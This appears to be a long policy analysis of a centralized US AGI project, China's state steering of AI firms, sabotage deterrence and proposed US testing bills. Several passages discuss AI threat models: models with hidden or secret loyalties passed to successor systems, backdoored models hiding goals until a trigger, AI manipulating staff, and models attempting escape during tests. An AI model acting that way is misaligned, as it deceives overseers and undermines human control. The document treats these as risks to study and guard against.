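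Nobody yet knows how to make such a case for AI far more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following her rules would therefore have to pause until the science improved. Her proposal is a serious attempt to put safety first, but it is hard to reconcile with the commission's wish to win a race. A president who had promised to reach AGI before China would be reluctant to give a group of scientists the power to stop the project.

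Letting junior staff stop a training run also carries a risk, because a spy or saboteur could do it. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. The person who carries out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A false alarm would then waste about an hour of computing, which is acceptable if the alarm is occasionally real.

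Automated research would put the most strain on these arrangements. If AI made development 30 times as fast, the project would do two and a half years of work at today's pace in a month, and human reviewers would need at least 30 times as many hours to check each month's work. The project could hire more reviewers, give some of the checking to AI or slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse favors a hard limit on the speedup. Such a limit would be simple to write into law, but a government in a race would give up the advantage it wants from automated research.

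### Speed

The main argument that a single project would be faster is that competing companies divide the country's chips between them. If four equal developers merged, they could train a model with four times as much computing power as any of them could use alone. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. The merger would therefore provide about a year's growth in computing power at once. If computing power accounts for half of AI progress and better methods for the rest, that is worth about six months of progress.

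The project would gain these six months only once. If it then advanced 25% more slowly than the competing companies would have, it would lose that gain within two years. If the merger interrupted research for six months, it would cancel the gain immediately. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expects a single project to bring more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. It concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the benefit of pooled computing power would outweigh these drawbacks.

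Losing staff would probably slow the project most in its first year. Gladstone admits that researchers used to San Francisco may not want to live at a remote site under close surveillance, but it expects many of the best to come because they regard the work as a calling. That is a guess, and it may be truer of people who already favor a national project. Gladstone says that a large fraction of the researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals. Strict vetting would exclude many of them, so the project would give up speed for security before it had trained any models.

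Pooling chips would help much more once AI systems did most of the research. Those systems run on chips, so a project with four times the chips could run four times as many AI researchers, and losing human researchers would matter less. A government that waited until then to centralize would therefore face less disruption than one that centralized while research still depended on people, but it would be taking over systems that were already far more dangerous to monopolize.

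A single project can pursue several technical approaches at once. The Manhattan Project developed several ways to enrich uranium and worked on two types of bomb, which saved it in 1944 when one design turned out not to work with plutonium. A government can also speed up development without merging the developers. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* takes as its model the 2020 program in which the US government funded and bought competing vaccines, two of which reached the public before the end of the year. The comparison is imperfect because vaccine makers knew what they were trying to make and how regulators would test it, but the program is still evidence against the assumption that a national emergency requires a single developer.

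A project created today would probably be slower than the companies for at least a year. Advocates of a crash program who expect superintelligence within two years should worry about this most, because the disruption would take up much of the time they think is left.

### Security

A single project would arguably be more secure than competing companies. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview, Kokotajlo reports that security experts at major AI companies share Gladstone's belief that China has already penetrated those companies. Security measures that might stop this would slow a company down relative to its competitors. A project with no domestic competitor could accept the delay, and it would have help from American intelligence agencies.

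A single project would also leave thieves with fewer targets. Suppose each of four developers has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Even if a single project attracted twice as much effort from thieves and faced a 40% risk, weights would be less likely to leak than with four developers.

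That calculation applies to terrorists or small states, which would be glad to steal any frontier model. China would mostly want the best one. If the leading company faces a 20% risk of theft and the project faces 40%, centralization doubles the risk of the theft that matters most to Washington. Forethought also thinks a single project would probably help keep dangerous models away from weaker groups but may not do much to stop China.

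The project could not become secure quickly either. Gladstone warns that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components that could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and that owners can't add adequate security to an existing building. If the government recognized the danger late, it would have to move its most valuable model weights into the kind of data center it considered insecure. If everything were at one site, a successful attack could also stop the whole program or force it to move to a less secure building.

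Forethought, whose authors say they aren't security experts, argues that the government could instead provide strong security for several developers, or require them to pay for it. The United States already does something like this with nuclear weapons. Since 1952, two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have designed them under government security while competing and checking each other's work. Protecting several AI developers would cost more than protecting one, and their staff would have to accept similar restrictions. Much of the improvement in security would come from those restrictions, which don't require merging the developers.

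### Safety

A single project would give the government authority over all the American developers. In the earlier example of companies that can't stop alone, the government could use that authority to pause them for six months, whereas the leading company could pause for two months by itself.

The project is much less certain to use the time for safety. If China responded by shortening the gap by two months, and the project spent half of the remaining lead on new capabilities, it would have two months for safety, which is no more than the leading company had to begin with. The project could still be a small improvement, because the company might not have spent its two months on safety.

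Forethought also thinks centralization could make a pause harder to defend politically if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China. Competition can help safety too, since companies publish safety research to appear responsible and search for faults in one another's models. A monopoly would lose that outside scrutiny unless it deliberately recreated it.

The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In an essay on principles for the AGI race, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders recalls that the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Hitler would not get a bomb. The project continued and tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution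 on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. She therefore proposes separating the people who track China's progress from those who build the AI, so that the builders can't exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster.

An AI project might not follow this precedent. The United States was still at war with Japan in 1945, and its leaders feared the bomb much less than many AI researchers fear superintelligence. Gladstone reports that a typical researcher on AI alignment puts the chance of losing control of a superintelligence somewhere between 10% and 80%. It based that range on conversations with only 12 current or former researchers at frontier developers, but officials who took it seriously would have a strong personal reason to be careful. Yet Gladstone also writes of these risks that "we can't afford to let fear of failure hold us back", which suggests that a race could easily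 override such caution.

A government could make it more likely that the time went to safety by deciding in advance how to use it. Congress could reserve a fixed share of the project's computing power for alignment research, and the board could refuse to approve another training run until that research met stated goals. Neither rule would guarantee success, but a president who wanted to skip the safety work would have to change the rules openly.

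Even six months may be far too little time to solve an open scientific problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. A ten-year delay would require both governments to restrain themselves, because no plausible American lead would last that long.

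### Power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that control of advanced AI could let a few people seize a country, even an established democracy. Today anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI that surpasses human experts could remove the need for their cooperation.

The first is open loyalty to a leader. If AI systems replaced soldiers and civil servants, a president could insist that they obey him, and nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Designers could also create this loyalty unintentionally, by training military robots to follow both the law and the president during a crisis without settling which comes first when the two conflict.

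AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of a project could order its AI researchers to build a next generation that secretly served him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. A later generation might help design military systems that passed every test and then helped carry out a coup. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they see a particular signal, so the basic idea is more than speculation.

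Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to systems that were superhuman at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The group wouldn't need to control the whole army to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

All three dangers would require AI much more capable than today's, and the first two would also require governments or armies to depend on it. The dangers apply to private companies too, since a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty just as a government official could. But a single project would make each of them worse. Competing developers can examine one another's systems with AI of similar strength, whereas outside auditors of a monopoly would have weaker tools than the people they were checking. If the project's own AI carried out the audit, it might share the hidden loyalty.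 The army would also have only one supplier, so a single act of tampering could affect all the AI it used.

Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralization would probably do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. That conclusion depends heavily on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Suppose a single project would reduce that risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk from misaligned AI is 8%, the project removes two points of risk and adds three. If it is 40%, the project removes ten points and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is 12%. Someone who shares Forethought's fear of dictatorship can therefore still support a national project if they are more pessimistic about alignment and believe the project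 would reduce that risk. Forethought doubts that the reduction would be large.

Supporters of a project can also reasonably reply that if automated research is going to put one company far ahead, the country will face a monopoly anyway, and voters can remove a president more easily than a chief executive. Forethought thinks the government could prevent such a monopoly without taking over. It could make the leading company offer cheap access to nearly its best models, or sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. A competitor starting from those weights would be behind but could still compete. Such rules would lower the leader's profits and create more copies of powerful weights for thieves to steal.

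### Secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Kokotajlo argued that a secret project would be especially dangerous. He expected only a few dozen people to be judging whether the newest systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He also expected the White House to hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman AI that this small group wrongly believed to be aligned.

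Kokotajlo thinks that telling the president the secret would not solve the problem, because a president who already regarded the technology as a vital national secret would see an employee who revealed a danger as a traitor. This is a strong objection to relying on government oversight alone, since the official best placed to stop the project might also have the most to gain from continuing it.

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race almost as hard whatever the United States published, and that China would learn about a secret project anyway. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though the work was hidden from Congress.

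Kokotajlo wants developers, and any government involved, to promise not to build AGI secretly. They would publish what their best internal systems can do, along with a safety case that employees could criticize without permission. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, but keep the weights secret. Many more people could then look for signs of misalignment, and the public would know how much power the project had.

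These safeguards conflict with the security Gladstone wants. A group of 10,000 outsiders would probably include some spies, and a competitor can use a model's answers to train its own. Monitoring would limit how much any one person could collect. The public reports are easier to defend, since a rival would learn little about how to build the system from a list of capabilities and an argument about safety. If officials thought outside access was too risky, they could start with hundreds of vetted researchers from universities and independent testing groups, which would still be many more people than a few dozen insiders.

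### Limiting the project's power

Forethought recommends four safeguards for any centralized project:

- Centralize as little as possible, preferably through a public-private partnership in which several organizations sell access to the models.
- Give legislative committees, the courts and ideally allied countries a role in oversight.
- Write formal rules that require the AI to follow the law and forbid officials to use it for personal or party advantage.
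- Divide authority inside the project so that no senior official can make the main decisions alone.

A project with enough power could ignore all four. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to competitors, but a monopoly that withdraws access loses only money, which its government can replace. Forethought has not seen a plan it considers strong enough. Part of its answer is that many people who would seize power if it were easy won't plan years ahead to make it easy. Safeguards that take time and effort to remove could therefore prevent some coups, even if they couldn't stop a determined president.

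Technical measures would make removing these safeguards slower and more visible. Different teams could control different stages of training, and several people could review every change to the code. Staff could record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places to reveal any later tampering. These measures would not expose a loyalty inserted during training, so auditors would also need the training data and the full history of the code.

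The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help with safety but much less with this problem. She limits it to technical questions, partly to avoid giving it too much power, and her report does not cover the wider danger of concentrated power. Her plan for stopping a coup from within the project includes an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That might work against a rogue scientist, but a president behind the coup would also command the military. Congress would need its own experts inside the project, with access to the most capable models and a way to warn both parties.

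Allies could provide another check. Belfield points out that for many of the steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Some of the most important of these companies are in the Netherlands and Taiwan, so those governments could threaten to withhold supplies if an American president ignored the partnership's rules. The threat would work slowly, because a project that already had its chips could continue for months or years without new ones.

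Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a collaboration between governments, though the group describes the series as work in progress and doesn't plan to take most of it further. On Forethought's podcast, its researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a possible model in Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and other countries set up in 1964. Members would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon, and a suitable voting structure might make a coalition led by the United States acceptable to the other members. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. Voting rights would protect the smaller members only as long as the country hosting the computers respected those rights.

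A narrower project might keep some of the benefits with less danger. In one version that Forethought describes, the government would do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share a nearly state-of-the-art model with several companies, which would adapt it and sell access. Officials could still stop a dangerous training run, and the companies' own experts could use strong models to check the government's models. A second version would leave the developers separate but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This version would be easier to reverse because the country would still have several working developers if the central body performed badly.

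## State control in China and the reactions of other governments

China has not merged its AI developers into a single state project either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and most of their competitors are private companies, but Chinese officials can block their releases, cancel their sales to foreigners and stop their staff from leaving the country, so the government has little need to own them. The greater danger is that the United States and China will each mistake the other's controls for preparations for war. For other countries, the more immediate problem is losing access to American models, which Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off overnight.

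### How China directs private developers

A Chinese developer has to register before it offers a chatbot to the public. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings, one with the national Cyberspace Administration for the algorithm and one with its provincial office for the generative AI service. The second applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. By February 28, 2026, companies had completed the second filing for 796 services and had registered another 481 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer could automate its own AI research without filing anything.

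The Communist Party has organizations inside many private companies. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 protects private business but also gives these organizations a role in guiding companies politically. Leaders also deal with founders in person, as in February 2025, when Xi Jinping invited technology executives, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting in Beijing on the private sector. Sometimes the state takes a tiny shareholding. In 2021 an investor backed by the Cyberspace Administration bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel is a similar arrangement.

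The government is also a customer and a supplier. According to the Cairo Review essay, China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) provides for state purchases of computing services, leasing of computing capacity and a national system to monitor and allocate it. Developers have good reason to accept this help because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the shortage makes it hard for them to serve users while training their next models. Officials who control scarce chips can attach conditions to their use without passing a law.

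The best-documented use of state power concerns Manus, which makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The public notice, as printed in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons beyond "laws and regulations".

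Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that officials did not want to lose the technology, data and engineers to an American competitor. Zhou thinks they disregarded the Singapore address because the business had developed in China. Officials could also object on separate legal grounds, since core AI algorithms are on China's list of restricted exports, according to TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again, as reported in China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), so the government had decided who could own the company without buying a stake in it.

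Data rules give Chinese officials another means of controlling AI developers. In September the Cyberspace Administration was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed permission to go abroad since earlier in the year, and in September officials extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays these travel reports from Bloomberg and adds that the policy is not a blanket ban.

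A published regulation supports the travel limits. Since September 15, it has allowed authorities to stop citizens who break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns that outsiders will not know how far these powers extend until officials use them.

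If the American government took over a developer, the developer's best researchers might leave for other countries. China can prevent much of that with travel bans, but a ban can't make a resentful researcher productive. It may also encourage ambitious young people to emigrate before they become important enough for officials to stop them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by InternetUA.

### Why Beijing may not need a takeover

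The Cairo Review essay calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little reason to seize companies because it can already compel them. A seizure could also backfire, because the developers rely on talented engineers, open research and commercial customers. If a nationalized developer lost its best people and spent its time reporting to officials, it could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power.

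The case of Ant Group, a financial technology company, supports this argument. In November 2020, financial regulators halted Ant's share sale, worth about $37 billion, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in public. They then made Ant restructure, and Ma gave up control in January 2023. Ant stayed largely in private hands, but nearly all Chinese executives must have noticed the warning.

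The essay expects Beijing to consider harder measures in five situations:

- A developer becomes indispensable but resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model contributes to a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
- A war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- An American or allied developer crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
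- Chinese developers come to rely on computing or money abroad that the state can't control.

The essay predicts that even then, officials would begin with stricter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over computing power. They would take ownership only of a company that was both essential and unmanageable. This is plausible, but no leading Chinese AI developer has publicly refused the military as Anthropic did, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Chinese leaders could also face an American breakthrough within about a year.

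### What Chinese leaders expect from AI

Xi's warnings about AI grew stronger during 2026. On July 8 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China (2026), in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, interprets the phrase as an escalation. Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he called for better safeguards against "loss of control". Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, considers the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far.

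DigiChina's *Forum* describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI, but expresses doubt that China's leaders clearly share Western researchers' worries about alignment. "Control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) sees China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the Party's need to stay in control. That need would exist even if superintelligence were impossible.

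On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, published a much more explicit warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some readers take the article as the journal's own view and that the article doesn't recommend slowing down. Chinese AI companies seem eager to automate research. Zhipu (Z.ai), for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take human-level AI seriously but give much less thought to AI far beyond it.

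The Chinese government's treatment of open models is probably better evidence of what it expects from AI than its speeches are. In 2026 it let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their strongest models, which anyone can download, including American competitors and the US military. Leaders who expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within two years would be unlikely to allow that. But China gives away little by publishing models that trail the best American ones, so the policy shows more about how officials rate today's models than about what they expect of later ones.

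Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks the danger of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change it.

In June and early July, China's Commerce Ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to three anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits could cover open models and might apply only to future ones. Officials also raised possible restrictions on who may fund AI startups. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed simple registration for basic open models, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the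 most sensitive ones.

Two of the sources described deep worry about Anthropic's Mythos. Chinese officials, like their American counterparts, seem to be responding to an existing model. Their concern about losing control of AI is probably sincere, but there is little sign that they have based any major decision on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

### How one country's caution alarms another

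AI could create a security dilemma, in which one state acts to protect itself, a rival cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive, and the rival takes precautions that leave both less secure.

1. American officials restrict a powerful model because criminals or spies might misuse it.
2. Chinese officials notice the secrecy, the vetted users and the involvement of intelligence agencies, all of which they would also expect from a weapons program.
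3. To be safe, they restrict their own models and researchers.
4. American officials find it harder to see what Chinese developers are doing, conclude that the companies work for the military, and add restrictions of their own.

This can happen even if neither side is paranoid. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that an American project is a weapons program. They would expect a new secrecy rule 90% of the time if it were one, and 60% of the time if the Americans only wanted to prevent misuse. After one such rule, they should raise their estimate to 27%, and after three independent ones to 46%. Admitting foreign inspectors would have the opposite effect, because weapons programs usually avoid it. If a weapons program would admit them 10% of the time and a harmless project 60% of the time, an inspection would lower the estimate from 46% to about 12%. The numbers are invented,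 but the example shows why a government can't reassure a rival with precautions that a weapons program would also take.

Events in 2026 partly fit this pattern. According to the Cairo Review essay, the US National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Chinese state media voiced concern about Mythos, and the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 called for a Chinese equivalent. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's coding tool starting July 10. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a company's principles limit military use.

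Many American analysts believe that China's developers are already effectively nationalized. The essay finds no evidence that those companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use models from American developers. If that is right, the American reading of Chinese controls is the step most likely to be mistaken. But Chinese military work would be secret, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring.

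Fear of an American weapon doesn't explain everything China did. Officials blocked the Manus deal before the United States imposed export controls in June, and they could have wanted to keep valuable technology and engineers at home for purely economic reasons. The Commerce Ministry's talks are the clearest case of one government's caution making the other more cautious.

### The threat of sabotage

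A frightened rival might attack an AI project instead of copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that any state openly seeking AI dominance should expect such attacks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reasoned that if the winner of a race to superintelligence lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate every other country. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project in either case.

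Rival governments would also have the means to disrupt the project. Their spies could learn about it from employees' phones and office messages. Saboteurs could then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, which might pass for ordinary technical trouble. If that failed, a rival could attack cooling systems or power plants through computer networks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

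Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a Manhattan Project for AI. Satellites could see a compound full of chips in the American desert, and the government's stated aim would give China a reason to attack it. Putting the data centers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues also think no realistic security program could keep out a superpower's spies, partly because so many researchers at American developers are Chinese citizens. They propose protecting models from terrorists and letting the great powers compete in making chips and drones.

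Deterrence of this kind depends on what leaders believe about AI. Suppose that losing to a rival's superintelligence and fighting a major war would be equally bad for China, and that sabotage would halve the danger from the American project but carry a 10% risk of starting such a war. Sabotage would then reduce China's expected harm only if its leaders put the chance of defeat or disaster from the project above 20%. Leaders who put it at 5% would not attack, so the threat of sabotage would not deter anyone. Given the mixed evidence about what Chinese leaders expect, it seems premature to say that the standoff already exists.

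*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks on AI projects under the plan could escalate into war, and that the threat of attack might not stop AI from advancing. It also argues that if developers became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival's only credible threat would be missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a problem for advocates of a highly secure national project such as Gladstone's, because the better its defenses against spies and hackers, the more violent an effective attack would have to be.

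Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They recommend telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that deterrence can work without long treaty negotiations. Two governments that could agree on inspections and on leaving their data centers vulnerable would already have much of what they need to agree to limit the projects themselves.

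Deciding when to attack would also be difficult. A satellite can't show whether a commercial data center is training a dangerous model or answering office workers' questions, and an attack could disable services that hospitals and banks use. Private developers are therefore harder to single out than a national project, and less provocative. But a rival that believed the forecasts would still fear a private developer that seemed about to build superintelligence.

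### Countries that depend on foreign models

The US export controls of June 2026 made no exception for allies. A British state institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet British customers lost access to the model along with everyone else. Froman compares the American position to China's hold over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. He thinks other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and slightly less advanced alternatives with their own risks, either domestic models or open ones, which are largely Chinese.

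Access to the most sensitive American models was even more limited. According to The Straits Times, Mythos was available only to some trusted US organizations in early July, after the controls on Fable 5 had ended. A bank in Germany or Japan could not use it to find weaknesses in its own software, though attackers might soon have similarly powerful tools. Each sudden restriction also gives US allies a reason not to build their economies on American AI, as Washington wants them to do.

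No government can switch off a copy of an open model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers. The value of this advantage depends on the user. Suppose an American model brings a company benefits of 100 a year and an open Chinese one 80, and the company expects a 20% chance of losing the American model during the year. The American model is still the better choice unless the harm from losing it would exceed 100. Most offices could cope with an outage like the 18 days in June. A power company or a ministry that had built the model into its daily operations might not, although it could reduce the damage by keeping an open model ready as a backup.

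Chinese models were already gaining users before the June controls, which strengthened the trend. In Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'*, the consultant George Chen names Mongolia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan as countries trying to build their own models on DeepSeek's, and expects low cost to matter greatly to poorer countries. Beijing has tried to benefit politically from this trend. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, describes how Beijing promoted "open source" and "inclusive AI" at the July conference in Shanghai. The government also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was part of a pitch to developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*.

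Open Chinese models offer only limited independence, however. Developers build some political censorship into the weights, and a country that relies on DeepSeek needs new versions to keep up. If the Commerce Ministry goes ahead with its limits, China's best models could become as hard for foreigners to obtain as Mythos. Foreign users would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

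## How state control differs from rules meant to stop dangerous systems

State control changes who builds and commands an AI system, while a rule meant to stop dangerous systems determines whether anyone may build or release one. A government can adopt either without the other. A government that took over OpenAI could keep training models at full speed. If Congress instead banned training runs above a certain size, OpenAI would still be a private company but would face more legal limits.

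Stopping rules can work case by case, as licensing does, or apply one limit to everybody, as a halt does.

| | State control | Licensing | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Put a developer's main decisions in the government's hands | Keep unsafe models from being trained or released | Keep everyone below a set level of AI |
| Who decides | Officials, or managers they appoint | A regulator, one model at a time | Lawmakers or treaty members, once for everybody |
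| What triggers action | Anything officials consider important | A request to train or release a model | A training run that would cross the limit |
| What happens by default | Development continues | The model waits | Training above the limit stays forbidden |
| Who is bound | The companies under control | Every developer in the country, though perhaps not the state | Everyone the law or treaty covers, ideally including governments |
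| How officials check compliance | Reports from inside the company | Tests and audits | Tracking chips and inspecting data centers |
| Typical failure | The state races, or abuses its power | Favoritism, backlogs or tests that miss the danger | Secret projects, or collapse of the agreement |

The default matters most when officials are too busy, divided or unsure to decide. A project under state control then keeps running, whereas a model that needs a license or is subject to a halt stays untrained or unreleased.

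Calls for safety rules can sound like calls for nationalization. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, urges people to "take control of the AI development process" through their governments, by which he means hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, written into law and built into the chips. He would also make developers of the most autonomous, general and capable systems pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Neither measure requires the state to own a developer or tell it what to build.

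### A Senate bill that contains both ideas

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put both ideas into one bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, would create a program in the Department of Energy to test any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold California's SB 53 uses. Developers of such systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. Nobody could give outsiders access to a system of this size without meeting those duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

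That comes to $365 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $417 billion in future leases listed in Anthropic's filing. A large developer could afford it, but the bill sets no maximum and a court could impose more.

The bill would require developers to take part in the program, but it sets no score that a model must reach and doesn't let the Energy Secretary forbid a release because of test results. Officials would look for signs of loss of control, deception and usefulness as a weapon, and then send the developer a formal report. A company whose model tried to escape in every test could still sell it after giving officials everything they asked for and receiving their report. The ban therefore stops companies that don't cooperate, which may not be the ones with dangerous models.

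*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, welcomes the bill as a first step but identifies two gaps. Developers would not have to disclose anything before they started training a model or used it internally, and the bill does not address developers abroad. The gap over internal use is the more serious one if AI takes over AI research, because a company could use an unreleased model to build a series of better ones without deploying any of them. The bill's definition of a developer does include a company that has taken steps to begin a training run, so officials could ask it for material early, but only if they knew about the run.

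The clause on nationalization directs the program to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". It doesn't give anyone the power to nationalize, and it specifies no probability or date. The bill also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include what many researchers would call human-level AI. An AI would qualify if it could work independently for long stretches, match people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

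The same clause gives the options two opposite purposes, "preventing or managing" the development of superintelligence. A government that wanted to manage it might buy a company and continue its work, but preventing it would require stopping every company, including any the government owned.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The idea may outlast the bill, since Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill uses the same words about nationalization.

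### An evaluator that cannot refuse

On June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary early access, OpenAI proposed compulsory testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The most capable models would have to go through an evaluation at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, before public release. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

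In a clause-by-clause markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) concluded that an evaluator with no power to refuse is a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached. The deadline weakens the requirement further, especially when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could finish only four evaluations in time and six new models arrived, OpenAI's plan would let two reach the public untested, while a license would make two wait, whether or not they were dangerous. Khan suggested a limited extension of the deadline as a compromise.

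OpenAI's approach would at least prevent officials from keeping a product off the market out of spite, a reasonable concern after the way the government shut down Fable 5. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. Publishing the findings would embarrass a company that ignored a serious warning, and victims of severe harm could still sue. These are good incentives to avoid ordinary failures, but they are much weaker against a catastrophe because no lawsuit can undo one.

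OpenAI also writes that no single company should decide how fast AI advances, but its plan leaves each release decision to the company that made the model, though it expects CAISI's measurements to help elected officials decide on stronger action later. Khan would reply that those measurements don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, so a licensing authority would have to choose between refusing nearly all models and approving them on weak evidence.

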